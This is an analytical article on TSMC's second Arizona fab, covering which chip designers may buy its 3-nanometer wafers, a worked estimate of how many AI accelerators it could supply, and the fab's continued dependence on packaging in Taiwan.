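In February 2026, Apple (2026) said it was on track to buy well over 100 million chips from TSMC Arizona that year, significantly more than in 2025. GeekRadar reports that by October Apple was describing them as parts for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. They can't include its newest phone processors, because Phoenix ran only N4 in 2026, while the A19 processor of autumn 2025 uses N3P, a later version of N3, as 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes. Apple evidently uses Phoenix for older or simpler chips. If that continues, the A19 and the M5, a Mac and iPad processor also made on N3P, would suit the second fab well, since both will be about two years old when it opens.

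Nvidia makes a more valuable product there. In October 2025, Huang signed the first American-made wafer of Blackwell, then the company's main AI accelerator, in Phoenix. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presents the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had reached volume production, and mentions 3-nanometer chips only in a list of processes that TSMC plans for Arizona.

AMD has been the most specific about its future plans, which seem to skip the second fab. It has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at the first fab. AMD (2026) announced in May that the sixth generation, codenamed Venice, was ramping up in Taiwan and would go to Arizona later. In December 2026 it said that it would make Venice on Phoenix's 2-nanometer line, which TSMC plans for the third fab, and later products on A14. AMD could still buy N3 wafers in Phoenix for the fifth-generation EPYC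 versions with the most cores, which use 3-nanometer dies, but it has announced no plan to do so.

HotHardware's *TSMC Is Building A Second Arizona Fab* named AMD, Apple and Nvidia as the fab's customers in its headline in 2022, although TSMC's press release had listed their chief executives only as guests. More recently, TrendForce cited a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that customers had gradually reserved capacity at the first three Arizona fabs. The newspaper names Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as companies taking geopolitical risk into account, but it does not say that each has booked N3 wafers.

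| Company | Known business in Phoenix | Link to the second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Over 100 million chips in 2026 | Inferred; largest Arizona customer and a heavy user of N3 |
| Nvidia | Blackwell wafers | Inferred; already makes accelerators in Phoenix |
| AMD | Fifth-generation EPYC validated; sixth to follow on N2 | Inferred; its announced plans are for other fabs |
| Qualcomm | No announced product | Inferred from press reports alone |

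Apple and Nvidia are the most likely buyers. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence against this, since chip designers seldom say which fab will make their wafers. AMD's statements about Phoenix are unusually detailed.

### What designers make on N3

N3 was at first used mainly for phone and PC chips. Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerators and AMD's older MI300 series both use 4-nanometer variants that TSMC counts in its 5-nanometer family, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains. The next round of accelerators moved to N3. AMD, Amazon and Microsoft say in their announcements that their chips below use a 3-nanometer process. For Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, that information comes from the trade press.

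| Chip | Use | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 and A19 Pro | Phones | N3P |
| Apple M5 | Macs and tablets | N3P |
| AMD EPYC, fifth generation, high-core-count versions | Servers | 3 nm |
| AMD Instinct MI350 series | AI accelerator | 3 nm for the compute dies |
| Amazon Trainium3 | AI accelerator | 3 nm |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | AI accelerator | 3 nm |
| Nvidia Rubin | AI accelerator | 3 nm |

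MediaTek also makes phone processors on N3. In April 2026, C.C. Wei named the base dies of high-bandwidth memory as another use of N3, according to TrendForce (2026). These dies are the control chips at the bottom of the memory stacks beside an AI processor, so a single accelerator may need N3 wafers for both its processor and its memory.

N3 brought in 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, as TSMC (2025) reported. By the second quarter of 2026 its share was 30%, still behind the 5-nanometer family's 33%, according to TSMC (2026). In the third quarter N3 became the company's largest source of wafer revenue, with 33% to the 5-nanometer family's 28%, according to 张. Over the year to that quarter, HPC rose from 57% to 68% of TSMC's revenue, while smartphones fell from 30% to 21%.

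TSMC does not say how much of its N3 revenue comes from AI. Even if every phone chip it sold were on N3, at least a quarter of N3 revenue would have to come from other products. The non-phone share is probably much higher, because many phone chips use older nodes. Some of that share comes from PC processors such as the M5, which TSMC counts as HPC along with AI chips.

### How many accelerators could it make?

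TSMC has not published a capacity figure for the second fab alone, and its 2022 target for both fabs implies only a range of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Four years later, on its Arizona page, TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from the whole site. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum guesses that the first fab processes 20,000 or more and that the second will process fewer, but gives no basis for either guess. Tom's Hardware expects volumes in 2027 to be limited.

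Suppose 10,000 wafers a month go to a single AI accelerator. That might be one large customer's share of a full fab, or everything the fab can process early in its ramp. The first fab was processing about that many in early 2025, a few months after it started volume production.

The number of dies on each wafer depends on their size. An 800 mm² die is close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, and the makers of the biggest accelerators use dies of about this size. A common approximation divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off:

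π × 300² / (4 × 800) − π × 300 / √(2 × 800) ≈ 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 64 whole dies

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for this product | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Die area | 800 mm² | Assumption |
| Whole dies per wafer | 64 | Calculation |
| Yield | 70% | Assumption |
| Working dies a month | 448,000 | Calculation |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | Assumption; Blackwell also has two large dies |
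| Accelerators a month | 224,000 | Calculation |

Over a year this comes to about 2.7 million accelerators, if packaging ruins none of them. The monthly figure falls to 160,000 at a 50% yield and rises to 288,000 at 90%.

A 70% yield is demanding for such a large die. In the simplest yield model, which assumes that defects are scattered at random, it allows only about 32 fatal defects on a wafer. But designers usually include more processor cores than they need and sell dies with the faulty cores switched off, so many imperfect dies are still usable.

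Several products will share the fab. A phone processor might measure 100 mm², which gives 640 dies per wafer. At an assumed 90% yield, the same 10,000 wafers would make about 5.8 million processors a month. At that rate, Apple's 100 million chips a year would take roughly 14,500 wafers a month, or about half to three-quarters of the 20,000 to 30,000 planned for the first fab. The real number may be lower, since chips for watches are small. Each wafer Apple takes at the second fab would mean about 22 fewer accelerators.

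### From an Arizona wafer to an AI accelerator

Before accelerator dies from a finished wafer can go into a server, they need advanced packaging, which joins them to each other and to their memory. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", named for the order of assembly.

TSMC starts by making an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. It tests the processor dies and bonds those that pass onto the interposer while the interposer is still part of a wafer. It places stacks of memory beside them, fills the gaps under the dies and seals everything in resin. It then thins the interposer from behind to expose its vertical connections and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small board that links it to the rest of the server, and then gets a lid and a final test. A failure at this stage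 is expensive because it can waste two large processor dies and all the memory next to them.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, a stack of memory dies with connections running vertically through it. AI models constantly move huge amounts of data in and out of memory, and an accelerator is idle much of the time if the data arrives too slowly. Thousands of short wires across the interposer solve much of that problem. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all HBM, and much of it will still come from Asia even if the processors are made in Phoenix.

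Packaging also takes a lot of capacity. Two 800 mm² dies and eight stacks of memory need an interposer of perhaps 2,800 mm², and by the formula above only about 12 of those fit on a wafer. The 224,000 accelerators in the example would need nearly 19,000 interposer wafers a month, almost twice the number of N3 wafers used for their dies. The formula is rough for pieces this large, but the need for interposer wafers is growing as packages get larger. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was already producing packages five times the area a scanner can print at once and was developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. In July, TSMC said that packaging capacity was still short, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

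None of this capacity is in Phoenix yet. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Blackwell chips made in Arizona would have to go to Taiwan for packaging because the site had no CoWoS line. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has fully disclosed where the chips are packaged now, but Taiwan remains the most likely place. A Blackwell chip made in Phoenix may well go to Taiwan for packaging and then to Texas, where Nvidia said in April 2025 that it would build AI supercomputers.

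Two companies are building plants in Arizona that could end the need to send chips elsewhere for packaging. TSMC had broken ground on its first packaging plant in Phoenix by April 2026. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the company would have CoWoS and 3D chip stacking there "before 2029", according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The American packaging company Amkor broke ground in October 2025 on a $7 billion plant in Peoria, about half an hour away, and said then that it expected to start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy packaging services from Amkor in Arizona, and the companies named CoWoS as one of the methods they had in mind.

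If the second fab and both packaging plants keep to their schedules, TSMC will make N3 wafers in Phoenix for several months before Amkor opens, and possibly for more than a year before TSMC can package them there itself. Apple will be Amkor's first and largest customer, so accelerators may not get priority there. Phone processors are easier to package and don't need HBM, so Apple's chips are the N3 products most likely to be both made and packaged in Arizona.

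### How much less dependent on Taiwan?

If the second fab opens in the third quarter of 2027, it will start N3 production at least four and a half years after Taiwan did. By then, Taiwan will have been producing N2 in volume for almost two years, and TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027. A14 is due to follow in 2028. TSMC plans to bring N2 to Phoenix only by the end of the decade, so Arizona's lag behind Taiwan is not shrinking quickly.

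The City of Phoenix says Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond once the company completes its announced fabs. The second fab's planned N3 production doesn't count toward that share because N3 is a 3-nanometer process.

A lag in process technology matters less if the best AI chips don't use the newest process, and until recently they did not. Blackwell was Nvidia's leading accelerator when TSMC began making it in Phoenix in 2025, but it uses a process from a family that TSMC introduced in 2020. Accelerator designers have tended to wait until a process is mature, partly because early defects affect their very large dies most. If that pattern continued, many AI chips would still use N3 in 2027 and 2028, and the second fab would be opening at a good time.

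AMD has now broken the pattern with its MI455X accelerator, launched in July 2026. TechNews' *超微 AI 晶片進擊，最新 GPU 與 CPU 產品採 2 奈米製程，台積助攻* (2026) reports that the chip uses N2, which had entered volume production less than a year earlier. If Nvidia and the cloud companies move as fast, the most powerful accelerators of 2028 will come from Taiwan, and Phoenix will make the previous generation. Those 2028 accelerators would probably still need some N3. AMD said in January 2026 that the MI455X combines 2-nanometer dies with 3-nanometer ones, since the parts that handle data traffic gain little from the newer process. Older accelerators also stay on sale for years when supply is short.

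The second fab's effect also depends on its size. TSMC took in roughly $15 billion from N3 in the third quarter of 2026. At $25,000 per wafer (an assumption, since TSMC doesn't publish its prices), that equals around 200,000 N3 wafers a month. Another 20,000 to 30,000 a month from Phoenix would add 10–15%. That would help customers who can't get enough wafers, but it would not replace Taiwan's output, and TSMC is also adding N3 capacity in Tainan.

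If a war, a blockade or an earthquake cut off Taiwan, TSMC's Phoenix site could keep processing N3 wafers for as long as it had materials and spare parts. But nobody in Arizona could turn those wafers into accelerators with CoWoS until Amkor and TSMC open their packaging plants. Intel has its own advanced packaging in the United States, but a customer would have to redesign its package and qualify the result, which would take many months. TSMC is still concentrating packaging in Taiwan. Its expansion is turning Taibao, a southern town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

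For AI chips, the packaging plants may matter more than whether the second fab opens in the third or fourth quarter of 2027. If packaging is delayed for long, even the best accelerator dies made in Phoenix would still depend on Taiwan, whereas opening the fab a few months late would reduce wafer output somewhat.
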